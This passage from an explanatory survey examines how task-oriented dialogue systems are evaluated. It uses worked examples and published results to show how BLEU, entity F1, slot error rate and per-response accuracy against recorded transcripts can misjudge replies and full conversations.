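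But a system isn't penalized for saying "goodbye" where the transcript has "What price range would you like?", because neither sentence contains an entity. The score also doesn't depend on what a reply says about its entities. "Da Marco has a free table" and "Da Marco has no free table" get the same score, and so do a train from Cambridge to London and one from London to Cambridge. Offering Bella Roma, which also meets the user's request, is penalized as much as offering a restaurant that doesn't. The question about the part of town still scores zero because it doesn't mention "australian".

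Eric and colleagues tested how well people do on these scores. They had collected 3,031 conversations between drivers and an in-car assistant, with crowd workers playing both parts. New workers then read the test conversations and wrote their own replies for the assistant. These replies scored 13.5 on BLEU (out of 100) and 60.7 on entity F1. The best model scored almost the same on BLEU, 13.2, but only 48.0 on entity F1. BLEU did not reflect the large gap in how often the replies contained the recorded facts, and a BLEU of 13 did not mean people had replied badly. The models also ranked differently on the two scores. A rule-based system had the lowest BLEU of the five, 6.6, but the second-highest entity F1, 43.8.

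### A wrong phone number

A sample conversation from Eric and Manning includes a user who asks for the phone number of a restaurant called The Missing Sock. The data set joins names into single tokens and uses placeholders for phone numbers, so the reply has seven tokens:

the phone number of the_missing_sock is the_missing_sock_phone

Take this as the reference response, and suppose that another system writes the same sentence but ends it with bella_roma_phone, the number of a different restaurant. Six of its seven single tokens match, along with five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four sequences of four. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty:

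$$\text{BLEU-4}=\left(\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\right)^{1/4}=\left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.81$$

The system's reply and the reference reply each contain two entities, but only the restaurant's name appears in both. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so entity F1 is 0.5, even though the user cannot call the restaurant because the system's reply lacks the correct phone number.

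Suppose a third system gives the right number but writes "the phone number for" instead of "the phone number of". The changed word is the fourth of seven, so every four-token sequence in the reply contains it. None of these sequences matches, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero. The table compares these two replies with the question about the part of town. ROUGE-L weights precision and recall equally.

| Score | Asks about the part of town | Gives the wrong number | Writes "for" instead of "of" |
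|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 with add-one smoothing | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| METEOR | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Entity F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Exact matching rejects both useful replies, the harmless rewording and the sensible question, but it also rejects the useless reply with the wrong phone number. Partial credit can give that useless reply a high score. BLEU-4 does so while still rejecting both useful replies. METEOR and ROUGE-L give the harmless rewording a good score, but they rate the wrong number at least as highly. Only entity F1 rates the rewording clearly above the wrong number, and it still ranks the wrong number above the sensible question. BERTScore would probably rate the wrong number highly too, since six of the seven tokens are identical and phone numbers tend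 to occur in similar sentences.

The BLEU score also depends on how responses are combined. Eric and Manning report the mean of the BLEU scores of individual responses. That mean is 0.40 for the reply with the wrong number and the reply asking about the part of town. The original definition of BLEU pools the n-gram counts first, which gives 0.35 for the same two replies.

### Slot error rate

Some systems first decide what to convey, for example a restaurant's name and phone number, and then pass this list of slots to a component that writes the sentence. Slot error rate checks the sentence against the list, so it needs no reference response and accepts any wording. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define it as

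$$\text{SER}=\frac{\text{added}+\text{missing}+\text{wrong values}}{\text{slots in the intended message}}$$

The reply with the wrong phone number has one wrong value out of two slots, an error rate of 50%. Under an older definition, any phone number would pass. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) replace each value with a placeholder such as "phone", then count only missing and redundant slots. Their method also cannot check yes-or-no slots, such as whether a hotel accepts dogs, because these have no value to replace.

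How much the difference matters depends on which errors a system makes. A sentence generator tested by Dušek and colleagues had a slot error rate of 4.27%, nearly all from omissions. But in a related task, tracking what users asked for in spoken conversations, wrong values made up 57.5% of the 2,506 slot errors that *AVERT* (2026) corrected.

Dušek and colleagues also found that BLEU can fail to reflect a large improvement in accuracy. Their training data paired lists of restaurant facts with descriptions by crowd workers, who often left facts out or added their own. The team corrected the lists to match the descriptions and retrained the generator. On the original test set, its slot error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, but its BLEU score also fell slightly, from 66.41 to 66.24. The human-written references in that test set had a slot error rate of 11.49%, so a generator that conveyed every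 fact correctly would often have differed from them.

The program that finds the slots in the text can make mistakes. The team's pattern-matching script misread 39 of 200 descriptions written by people but only 2 of 400 written by the generator, whose phrasing was more predictable.

Slot error rate compares a response with an intended message, which it takes as given. If a system chooses to ask which part of town the user prefers and does so clearly, the error rate is 0% when measured against that choice. If the intended message instead comes from the transcript, which confirms the cuisine, the same question omits one slot and adds another. The transcript's message has only one slot, so the error rate is 200%.

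## Why an appropriate reply can be marked wrong

Exact matching, BLEU and entity F1 all compare a system's reply with the one in the transcript. But the transcript holds only one reply at each point, and another competent assistant might have said something else.

*Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context* (Zhang, Ou and Yu, 2019) gives some idea of how many replies can suit one dialogue history. The paper's system generated five replies at each of 100 points in MultiWOZ conversations, and three judges rated every reply as good, OK or invalid. Across the test data, each set of five replies contained, on average, 3.4 different types of dialogue act. The judges still rated 63% of the replies good and 27% OK.

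### A ceiling on the score

A system that always answers dialogue history $h$ with reply $y$ matches the transcript with probability $p(y\mid h)$, the probability that the operator (the person or program playing the assistant) gives that reply after $h$. Suppose that, at some point in a booking, operators ask about the price range 50% of the time, the area 30% of the time and the party size 20% of the time. A system that always asks about the price range will score 50% here, and one that always asks about the area will score 30%, even if the two questions are equally useful.

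A system could also vary its replies, giving $y$ with probability $q(y\mid h)$. Its expected score is then

$$\sum_y q(y\mid h)\,p(y\mid h)\ \le\ \max_y\, p(y\mid h)$$

The left side is a weighted average of the probabilities $p(y\mid h)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. No system's expected accuracy at this point can therefore be higher than 50%, however good its replies are, although a system might score higher by luck on a small test set. A system that asked each question as often as the operators do would have an expected accuracy of only $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$.

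The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of these largest probabilities over all its points. Researchers can rarely calculate it, because a long history seldom occurs twice and each transcript shows only one reply. A score such as the Hybrid Code Network's 55.6% on task 6 is therefore hard to interpret, since the system may have made many mistakes or may have been close to the ceiling.

### Four questions in any order

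*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Multiple Answers*, by Rajendran, Ganhotra and colleagues, compares two conversations that begin with the same request for French food for six people. One assistant asks for the location and then the price range, while the other asks for the price range and then the location. Both get the information they need.

An invented example shows how much this can lower per-response accuracy. A user wants to book a restaurant but has not yet mentioned the cuisine, area, price range or party size. The recorded assistant asks for all four, with each of the 24 possible orders equally likely. The system under test always asks for the first missing item in the order cuisine, area, price range, party size, so it never repeats a question or asks a useless one.

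At the first turn, the system asks about the cuisine, and the recorded assistant does so with probability 1/4. The test program then supplies the recorded question and the user's answer, whatever the system asked. Three slots are still missing, so the next match has probability 1/3. The one after that has probability 1/2, and the last question must match because only one slot is left. The expected per-response accuracy is

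$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac14+\frac13+\frac12+1\right)=\frac{25}{48}\approx 52\%$$

All four questions match with probability $\frac14\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac12\cdot 1=\frac1{24}$, so the per-dialogue accuracy is about 4%. Asking the questions in a different order would not help, since the recorded assistant is equally likely to ask about any missing slot. In a live conversation, the system would ask its four questions and could always search the database afterward.

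The next table gives the same system's scores against three recorded assistants. The third also chooses at random between two wordings of each question, while the system always uses the same one.

| Recorded assistant (invented) | Per-response accuracy | Per-dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the system's order and wording | 100% | 100% |
| Asks in random order | 52% | 1 in 24 |
| Asks in random order, with two wordings | 26% | 1 in 384 |

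Real operators have habits, so the order of their questions is more predictable than this. A system can then raise its score by learning the most common order, even if users would be just as happy with another. Rajendran and colleagues point out that the problem also affects training. A system that learns by imitation becomes less likely to ask about the price range first each time it trains on a conversation in which the assistant asked about the location first. They also built a version of the bAbI tasks that accepts any sensible order.

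### Wording, search results and detail

Other mismatches involve only the wording. In one of the concierge chats that Bordes and colleagues collected, a customer asks about the earliest availability and the operator answers "i'll check". The memory network ranked "i'm on it" first, followed by "i'll find out", "i'll take a look", "i'll check" and "i'll check into it". The researchers considered all five equivalent, but only the fourth matches the transcript. For this reason, they scored the network as correct on these chats whenever the operator's actual reply was among its top ten choices, and it still scored only 16.7%.

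Several database results may also be equally good. The original bAbI tasks avoid this by giving each restaurant in a set of search results a different rating, so that only one is the correct next suggestion. Conversations between people have no such rule. In a MultiWOZ example that Zhang and colleagues discuss, nine hotels meet the user's requirements, and the worker playing the assistant recommends the Acorn Guest House. If workers chose among the nine at random, a system would name the same hotel as the worker one time in nine. The researchers replaced names with placeholders before computing BLEU, so a recommendation of any hotel could match. But recommending an unsuitable hotel then gets the same BLEU score as recommending a suitable one.

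With nine hotels to choose from, the worker could also have asked which area the user preferred. *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Saley, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the recorded assistant did ask. When a user wants to know whether the town has any British restaurants, the assistant says there are quite a few and asks which part of town the user will be dining in. GPT-4 instead described two restaurants, with their addresses and postcodes, and offered to list more. MAKER, a system trained on such conversations, replied that there were no British restaurants. Exact matching would give GPT-4's true reply and MAKER's false one the same score of zero. GPT-4's extra detail can still be a fault. Saley and colleagues argue that a voice assistant in a car should keep its answers short to avoid distracting the driver.

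An experiment by Zhang, Ou and Yu helps separate the choice of what to convey from the choice of words. When their system chose its own dialogue acts and slots, its BLEU score was 18.6 out of 100. When they gave it the acts and slots of the recorded reply, it scored 27.3. Two other systems in their comparison improved from 16.3 to 29.0 and from 23.6 to 30.4. Even with the recorded acts and slots, the sentences all three systems produced had limited overlap with the recorded ones.

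### The Australian restaurant

In Eric and Manning's example of the Australian restaurant, the recorded reply confirms the user's request, while their model's reply asks about the part of town. They considered the model's question more directed because the answer would narrow down the restaurants to suggest. They proposed a more forgiving test based on beam search, which keeps several likely replies instead of one. A system could then presumably get credit if the recorded reply was among them.

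But confirming may have been the better choice for the recorded assistant. The user was speaking, and the assistant had to rely on a speech recogniser, which might confuse "Australian" with "Austrian". Suppose that the recogniser is right with probability $c$, that confirming takes one extra exchange, and that catching a mistake immediately saves $k$ exchanges later. Confirming then saves $(1-c)k$ exchanges on average, so it is worthwhile when

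$$(1-c)k>1,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c<1-\frac1k$$

If a mistake would waste four exchanges, the assistant should ask the user to confirm whenever it is less than 75% sure. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) review systems that explicitly model uncertainty to cope with recognition errors in noisy places, in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*.

Eric and Manning's model did not have this problem. The transcribed speech in task 6 makes the cuisine clear, so asking about the area saves time. Each assistant may have asked the right question given the information available to it.

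Converting speech to text probably also lowers the highest accuracy a system can reach. If the recorded assistant confirmed only when it was unsure what it had heard, a system given a clean transcription cannot reliably predict whether the assistant confirmed or moved on.

### Imitating a different machine

A further complication in Task 6 goes back to the competition described in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014). An error analysis by Williams and colleagues found several systematic differences between the training and test conversations. They explain that the challenge deliberately used different dialogue policies for the two sets, meaning different rules or learned strategies for deciding what the assistant does next.

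This makes sense for the original competition, because a good system should work out what a user wants even when the user is talking to an unfamiliar assistant. But per-response accuracy on task 6 measures whether a system predicts the assistant's replies, so a system that perfectly learned the habits of the assistants in the training data would lose marks wherever the assistant in the test data behaved differently.

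The published scores fit this explanation. Bordes and colleagues kept the competition's test set and split the other conversations into training and validation sets. The table compares validation and test results for their hand-written rules and for Eric and Manning's copy-augmented model.

| System and score | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, per-response accuracy | 40.7% | 33.3% |
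| Copy-augmented model, per-response accuracy | 59.2% | 48.0% |
| Copy-augmented model, BLEU | 72.7 | 56.0 |
| Copy-augmented model, entity F1 | 72.3 | 72.9 |

For all six models that Eric and Manning tested, per-response accuracy was 9 to 12 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, and BLEU scores were 15 to 18 points lower, while entity F1 differed by less than two points. The models produced the recorded names and other database values about equally well on both sets, but were worse at predicting the rest of the assistant's replies on the test set. Some of the drop may be due to researchers choosing a model's settings to suit the validation set, but that would not readily explain why entity F1 held steady.

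An existing system can also influence the answer key more directly. When Williams and colleagues labelled their company's customer-support logs, they sometimes found several suitable actions at the same point in a dialogue. In those cases they marked the existing rule-based system's choice as correct, so a new system was marked wrong for choosing an equally suitable alternative. The Hybrid Code Network overtook the old system despite this disadvantage, which strengthens the result. If it had lost narrowly, the comparison would have been hard to interpret.

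### When matching is a fair test

Some tasks do have a right next step. Williams and colleagues give the example of a bank's system, which must make sure that a customer has logged in before it retrieves account information. If the bank prescribes a single procedure and the transcripts follow it, $p(y\mid h)$ is 1 for the required action, and a mismatch is a real error. The wording can still vary, so it is better to compare actions than sentences.

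Baidya, Das and Gao (2025), in *The Behavior Gap*, offer some evidence for comparing dialogue acts even where no rule dictates them. They gave language models the history of recorded conversations between customers and human experts, and compared the acts in each model's reply with those in the expert's. GPT-4o rated its own replies from 1 to 5 for coherence, specificity, effectiveness and user satisfaction. On most of these measures and tasks, replies scored higher when their acts largely agreed with the expert's. Telling GPT-4o which acts the expert had used also raised its replies' ratings, by an average of 22.4% on 53 long product-support conversations.

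These results suggest that an expert's choice of act is often good, but not that other choices are wrong. No person rated the replies, and GPT-4o served as both the system and the judge. Telling a model what the expert did next also gives it some of the expert's knowledge of the product. Because the recorded history follows the expert's plan, a reply that continues that plan may seem more coherent than one that starts a different but equally good plan.

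A second defence of matching is that a score can be too low for every system and still rank them correctly. Let $a_s$ be the share of system $s$'s replies that are appropriate, and $r_s$ the share of those appropriate replies that match the transcript. If inappropriate replies never match, then

$$\text{per-response accuracy of } s = a_s\,r_s$$

Accuracy ranks systems in the same order as appropriateness if $r_s$ is the same for every system, but the order can reverse if $r_s$ differs. Suppose 90% of one system's replies are appropriate and 40% of those match, while 70% of another's are appropriate and 60% of those match. The first system's accuracy is 36% and the second's is 42%.

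It is most plausible that BLEU will rank systems in the same order as their success rates when the systems have a similar design. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran their system DarwinTOD on MultiWOZ with four different language models. The success rate, which measures whether the system met the user's requests, ranged from 91.4% to 96.5%, and BLEU ranged from 20.0 to 22.2. Both scores ranked the four versions in the same order, on the original data and on a corrected edition. The version with the highest BLEU score also had the highest success rate, although a BLEU score of 22 would be a poor guide to how often it succeeded.

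The condition is likely to fail when one system has trained on the transcripts and another has not. The trained system learns the recorded assistants' phrasing and habits, so more of its appropriate replies match the reference responses. *Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2025) attributes the higher BLEU scores of a trained Llama 3.2 model to this resemblance. In a sample conversation from the same paper, AutoTOD, which relies on instructions to a language model, wrote replies that were longer and more descriptive than the reference responses.

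Saley and colleagues found that such a difference can reverse a ranking. On MultiWOZ, MAKER had a BLEU score of 18.8, compared with 13.0 for their own system, SyncTOD, which uses GPT-4. Two judges rated the replies for appropriateness from 1 to 5, and gave MAKER an average of 4.38 and SyncTOD 4.68. There were only two judges and the gap was modest, but SyncTOD also scored higher on consistency with the dialogue history and the database, 4.74 to 4.29. The ranking reversed even though SyncTOD is designed to imitate the transcripts. Small trained models predict how long the recorded reply will be and what kinds of entity it will mention, and pass these predictions to GPT-4 as hints.

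The condition can also fail between two versions of one system. Suppose a developer finds that the recorded operators confirm every detail, even when users type their requests clearly. The developer removes the unnecessary confirmations from the new version. Users can then book a table in fewer exchanges, but the new version's per-response accuracy falls because it matches fewer of the recorded replies.

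## Why turn-by-turn scores can miss a failed conversation

A system can also match nearly every reference response and still fail to book the table the user asked for. This can happen because the standard test supplies the correct history at each turn, so the system's earlier mistakes don't carry over, and because averaging gives a greeting as much weight as the API call that makes the booking.

### A wrong booking with 90% accuracy

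The invented conversation below extends the earlier booking to ten outputs. The user again wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. When the system asks for the party size, she answers "four, and two of us are vegetarian", but the system searches for a table for two. As in the bAbI database, each restaurant takes parties of only one size.

| Output | Recorded assistant | System in the test | System with a live user |
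|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets the user | Same | Same |
| 2 | Asks about the price range | Same | Same |
| 3 | Asks about the party size | Same | Same |
| 4 | Search: Italian, centre, cheap, 4 people | Search: Italian, centre, cheap, 2 people | Search: Italian, centre, cheap, 2 people |
| 5 | Offers Da Marco | Same | Offers Piccolo |
| 6 | Asks for a day and time | Same | Same |
| 7 | Booking: Da Marco, Friday, 7 pm, 4 people | Same | Booking: Piccolo, Friday, 7 pm, 2 people |
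| 8 | Says the table is booked, reference K7Q2 | Same | Says the table is booked, reference M4T8 |
| 9 | Asks if she needs anything else | Same | Same |
| 10 | Says goodbye | Same | Same |

Nine of the ten outputs match, so per-response accuracy is 90%. After output 4, the test program replaces the system's search with the recorded one and adds the restaurants it found. Da Marco is then in the history when the system produces output 5, and the system can copy "4 people" from the recorded search into output 7. With a live user, nothing corrects the search, so one wrong number makes four outputs wrong. The user has no reason to object, because neither the offer nor the confirmation mentions the party size.

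Another system might open with "Hi" where the recorded assistant said "Hello" and match every other response. It would also score 90%, but it would book the right table. Per-dialogue accuracy cannot distinguish the two systems either, because it counts the dialogue as failed for both.

The weight of stock sentences also affects comparisons between versions of a system. Let $s$ be the share of outputs that are stock sentences, $b$ the share of those that the system gets right, and $a$ the share it gets right of everything else. Then

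$$\text{per-response accuracy} = s\,b+(1-s)\,a$$

In the sample conversation from Williams and colleagues, 11 of the 16 outputs were stock sentences, so $s$ is about 0.69. Raising $a$ by ten percentage points, through more correct searches and phone numbers, adds 3.1 points to the score, while raising $b$ by only five points adds 3.4. A developer could weight API calls more heavily, but no weighting would reveal the failed booking at output 7, because that output is correct in the test.

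### What a supplied history hides

The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) distinguishes static tests, in which a model's reply has no effect on later turns, from interactive ones, in which it does. A small calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a system gets a reply right with probability $p$ when all its earlier replies were right, and with probability $q$ once its own history contains a mistake. A supplied history never contains the system's mistakes, so its expected per-response accuracy is simply $p$. In a live conversation with $T$ outputs, the first $t-1$ replies are all right with probability $p^{t-1}$, and the expected share of right replies is

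$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p^{t-1}p+(1-p^{t-1})\,q\right]=q+(p-q)\,\frac{1-p^T}{T(1-p)}$$

With ten outputs, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the system gets 76% of its live replies right. A second system with $p=0.88$ and $q=0.85$ is slightly worse at first but recovers well, and it gets 87% right. The static test would rank the second system lower, with a score of 88% against 90% for the first.

Per-dialogue accuracy avoids this problem. The supplied history and the system's own history are identical until the system's first mismatch, so a dialogue in which every output matches would have gone the same way live.

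An example from Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, shows why $q$ can be low. An assistant asks a traveller what departure time works, the traveller answers "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all flights, and let $\tilde\ell_j(x)$ equal 1 if flight $x$ meets the requirement that the assistant recorded at turn $j$. The flights still under consideration after turn $i$ are

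$$\mathcal{X}_i=\{x\in\mathcal{X}:\tilde\ell_j(x)=1\ \text{for all}\ j\le i\}$$

Each further requirement can only shrink this set, so the flight the traveller wants stays excluded unless the assistant revises the faulty entry. If the traveller rejects a proposed flight, the assistant can tell that something is wrong but not which entry caused it. The paper's method estimates which entry is most likely wrong, then checks or deletes it. In free-form conversations, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the strongest alternative. A static test doesn't measure this ability, because the recorded user never reacts to the system's own proposals.

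Supplying the system with the recorded history does not correct every misunderstanding. A system that misreads "Not before 6 p.m." can pick up the right meaning if the recorded assistant goes on to mention evening flights. Otherwise, it may misread the phrase again at the next turn.

Experiments with language models suggest that a model's earlier replies often affect its later ones, though not always for the worse. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took completed conversations in which a simulated user had revealed the details of a task over several messages. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's replies before the final answer with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, 303 of 595 failed conversations then succeeded and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed, raising the success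 rate from about 69% to 75%.

In 76 of 157 conversations that had failed even though the model could do the task from a single complete message, replacing one earlier reply turned the failure into a success. That figure overstates the effect of the replacements, because the researchers tried about six per conversation and a model can give a different answer when it is run again. They compared replacements with reruns on 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that the replacements still helped more. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the result, 35 harmed it and 127 made no difference.

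Earlier mistakes may sometimes have little effect on later replies. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that process sound and images, compares ordinary conversations with ones in which correct answers replace all of the model's earlier replies. The correct history could raise scores, but the improvement was not always obvious. Earlier mistakes probably matter more in a booking than in a series of loosely connected questions, because the search, the offer and the reservation all depend on the same few values. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that in tasks with this kind of dependence, models fill in missing details too early and then have trouble correcting them.

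### Logs that stop at the first error

A different bias arises when transcripts stop at a mistake, as in the customer-support logs of Williams and colleagues. The existing system got 64.9% of the test dialogues about forgotten passwords entirely right, and 42.1% of those about account access. A new system tested on these transcripts has an advantage because the ones that stop early give it fewer turns to get right.

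An invented case shows the size of this advantage. Two equally good systems each get a reply right 80% of the time, independently of each other and of earlier turns, and full dialogues have three system turns. The old system, which produced the logs, passes $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the dialogues. It fails at the first turn in 20% of them and at the second in 16%, so the new system faces one turn, two turns and three turns in 20%, 16% and 64% of the dialogues. The new system therefore passes

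$$0.2\times0.8+0.16\times0.8^2+0.64\times0.8^3\approx 59\%$$

It looks eight points better although it is no better at all. $\Delta P$, which compares how often each system stays correct for longer, removes this advantage. In this example each system outlasts the other in 33% of dialogues and they tie in the rest:

$$\Delta P = 0.33-0.33 = 0$$

Because $\Delta P$ depends only on what happens up to the first error, the supplied history cannot inflate it. But it treats all errors alike. A system that picks an odd greeting but then solves the customer's problem ranks below one that greets her properly and fails at the next step.

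### Sixteen systems in full conversations

*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether scores on single turns predict success in whole conversations. The researchers assembled 16 systems for MultiWOZ from published components. In a traditional pipeline, one component interprets the user's message, a state tracker records what the user wants, a policy chooses the next dialogue act, and a text generator puts that act into words. Four of the systems kept all these steps separate, ten merged some of them, and two used a single model for everything.

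Each system then talked to a user simulator that followed hand-written rules to work through a list of constraints and questions. The team drew up 1,000 user goals: 328 involved one domain, such as restaurants, 549 involved two and 123 involved three. A conversation succeeded if, within 20 exchanges, the system offered something that met all the user's constraints and answered all her questions.

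Each group in the table compares components that did the same job in otherwise identical systems. The single-turn scores come from tests on recorded conversations. State accuracy is the share of turns at which the tracker has every value right.

| Component | Model | Score on single turns | Success in full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | Retrieval module | BLEU 33.1 | 80.9% |
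| Text generator | SCLSTM | BLEU 51.6 | 43.0% |
| Policy and text generator | MDRG | BLEU 18.8, success 61.0% | 19.2% |
| Policy and text generator | HDSA | BLEU 23.6, success 68.9% | 34.3% |
| Policy and text generator | LaRL | BLEU 12.8, success 79.2% | 47.7% |
| State tracker | MDBT | State accuracy 15.6% | 18.8% |
| State tracker | SUMBT | State accuracy 46.7% | 27.8% |
| State tracker | TRADE | State accuracy 48.6% | 22.4% |
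| State tracker | COMER | State accuracy 48.8% | 17.3% |
| Whole system | TSCP | BLEU 15.5, success 45.3% | 11.8% |
| Whole system | DAMD | BLEU 16.6, success 60.4% | 48.5% |

The largest reversal concerns the text generators. The retrieval module picks a random MultiWOZ sentence that performs the chosen dialogue act. Its BLEU score is low because the wording often differs from the reference response, but a person wrote each sentence for that purpose. SCLSTM composes its own sentences and had a slot error rate of 3.1%. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that avoiding slot errors matters more than a high BLEU score. The simulator may also have exaggerated the gap, because its language-understanding component was trained on MultiWOZ and may have interpreted the retrieved sentences more accurately.

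HDSA scored almost 11 points higher than LaRL on BLEU but 13 points lower on success. LaRL was tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation. In full conversations, the system with LaRL offered something that met all the user's constraints 69% of the time, compared with 39% for the system with HDSA.

The single-turn success rate ranked MDRG, HDSA and LaRL in the same order as full conversations did, while BLEU put LaRL last. BLEU's reliance on word overlap, rather than the supplied history, therefore seems to explain the wrong ranking of HDSA and LaRL. The single-turn success rate also ranked the two whole systems correctly, but TSCP's rate fell from 45.3% when it continued recorded conversations to 11.8% when it had to conduct its own. Part of that drop may reflect the different way of calculating success and the simulator's unfamiliar phrasing, but some drop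 is to be expected when mistakes stay in the history.

For example, in one sample conversation, a system's SUMBT tracker missed the user's price range. The missing value caused the policy to choose the wrong actions, and the simulated user kept asking for a postcode that the system never gave.

Success rates fell as tasks covered more domains. On 100 goals of each kind, DAMD succeeded on 65% with one domain, 34% with two and 12% with three. If each domain were a separate task with a 65% chance of success, three in a row would succeed 27% of the time. The best pipeline fell only from 87% with one domain to 69% with three, slightly above the 66% expected from the same calculation. Accumulating errors could explain DAMD's steeper decline. The limit of 20 exchanges could also have contributed, since its three-domain conversations averaged 18.6.

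### Five of the systems with people

The simulator is only a substitute for users, so the team hired 100 crowd workers to talk to each of five systems. The workers judged whether they had completed their task and rated the appropriateness of the replies from 1 to 5. The last column gives the paper's reported correlation between simulated and human evaluation for each system.

| System | Main components | Success with simulator | Success with people | Appropriateness | Correlation |
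|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate components, retrieved sentences | 80.9% | 62% | 3.69 | 0.57 |
| 6 | SUMBT tracker, retrieved sentences | 27.8% | 27% | 2.91 | 0.72 |
| 11 | LaRL | 47.7% | 23% | 2.41 | 0.53 |
| 13 | SUMBT tracker and LaRL | 40.4% | 14% | 2.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 | DAMD | 48.5% | 23% | 2.65 | 0.55 |

System 1 ranked first with both the simulator and people, although nearly four in ten people failed to complete their task with it. System 13's success rate fell by almost two thirds when people replaced the simulator. Takanobu and colleagues attribute such drops to the variety of human language. The systems and the simulator had all learned from the same limited set of conversations, so the simulator rarely produced wording that was unfamiliar to the systems.

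System 6 ranked last of the five systems in simulation but second in the human evaluation. With 100 conversations per system, its four-point lead over systems 11 and 16 in the human evaluation could easily be chance. But it trailed both by about 20 points in simulation, and people also rated its replies second for appropriateness, so its last place in simulation was probably misleading.

Takanobu and colleagues call the correlation moderate and consider simulation a valid substitute early in development. The success rates in the table support this only for large differences between systems. The Pearson correlation between the two columns of success rates is 0.84 across all five systems, but −0.30 when system 1 is excluded.

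The evidence against BLEU is also incomplete because the live tests did not include SCLSTM or HDSA, so both reversals were found only with the simulator. Simulators built on large language models still differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people and reports that the simulators volunteer more information and push back less when a conversation goes wrong.

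### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Some benchmarks still use recorded histories to test language models that call APIs. *ToolTurns* lists ToolDial and DialogTool, both from 2025, among the benchmarks that fix the history in advance. Other benchmarks let a simulated user respond to what the agent does.

*Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scored the same agents on individual turns and on full conversations, using a customer-support data set built for *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024). The turn-level test gave the agent a recorded history and checked whether it chose the recorded action, either a particular API call or a reply to the customer. In the full conversations, GPT-4 played the customer and judged whether the agent had reached the goal. ReAct prompts a model to reason about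 the next step, while Pre-Act prompts it to plan all the remaining steps.

| Agent | Action recall on single turns | Goals completed in full conversations | Goals completed in delivery cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 0.44 | 32% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with Pre-Act | 0.54 | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained for Pre-Act | 0.92 | 82% | 60% |

The turn-level and overall conversation scores rank the three agents identically, so a static test can identify the better agent, but it poorly predicted how much better that agent would be. Changing the prompting method raised action recall by 10 points and doubled the share of completed goals, while the trained Llama model gained another 38 points in recall but only 18 in completed goals. The ranking also didn't hold for deliveries, one of the five types of case in the full conversations, where the Llama model did no better than GPT-4 with ReAct.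 Three agents are too few to show that the agreement would hold generally, since a random ordering would match one time in six.

The system that does best on the first turn may not do best after several. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) gave 11 coding agents 72 software bugs to fix, had a simulated developer respond to each attempt, and ran the software's tests after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in one turn, 31.9%. By the eighth turn GPT-6-Astra had fixed the most, 81.9%, and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. Small gaps mean little, since each bug accounts for 1.4 percentage points, and fixing software differs from tasks like booking a table. But the result is relevant to any task where the user can correct the system, because giving a good first reply and responding well to correction are different skills.

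Conversation also makes the same kind of work harder. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test based on sales and customer-service software, leading agents succeeded at about 58% of single-turn tasks and about 35% of multi-turn tasks.

An average over parts of a conversation can still rank systems reliably, as *ToolTurns* shows. Each of its conversations contains three requests, and the simulated user bases the later ones on what the agent has already said, so mistakes stay in the history. The best of nine agents, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of single requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. Averaging over single requests made the agents look more dependable than they were, but it ranked them almost identically to the whole-conversation score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Unlike per-response accuracy, this average gives no credit for greetings, and it counts whether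 the agent resolved a request rather than whether it repeated a recorded reply.

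## What human judges say about replies that metrics have scored

Per-response accuracy can be wrong about single replies and whole conversations and still rank systems roughly as people would. To test whether a metric does this, researchers ask judges to rate replies already scored with it. Nearly all of these experiments test word-overlap metrics, embedding metrics or entity F1. No published study seems to correlate exact-match per-response accuracy with human ratings across several task-oriented dialogue systems.

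### Exact matching

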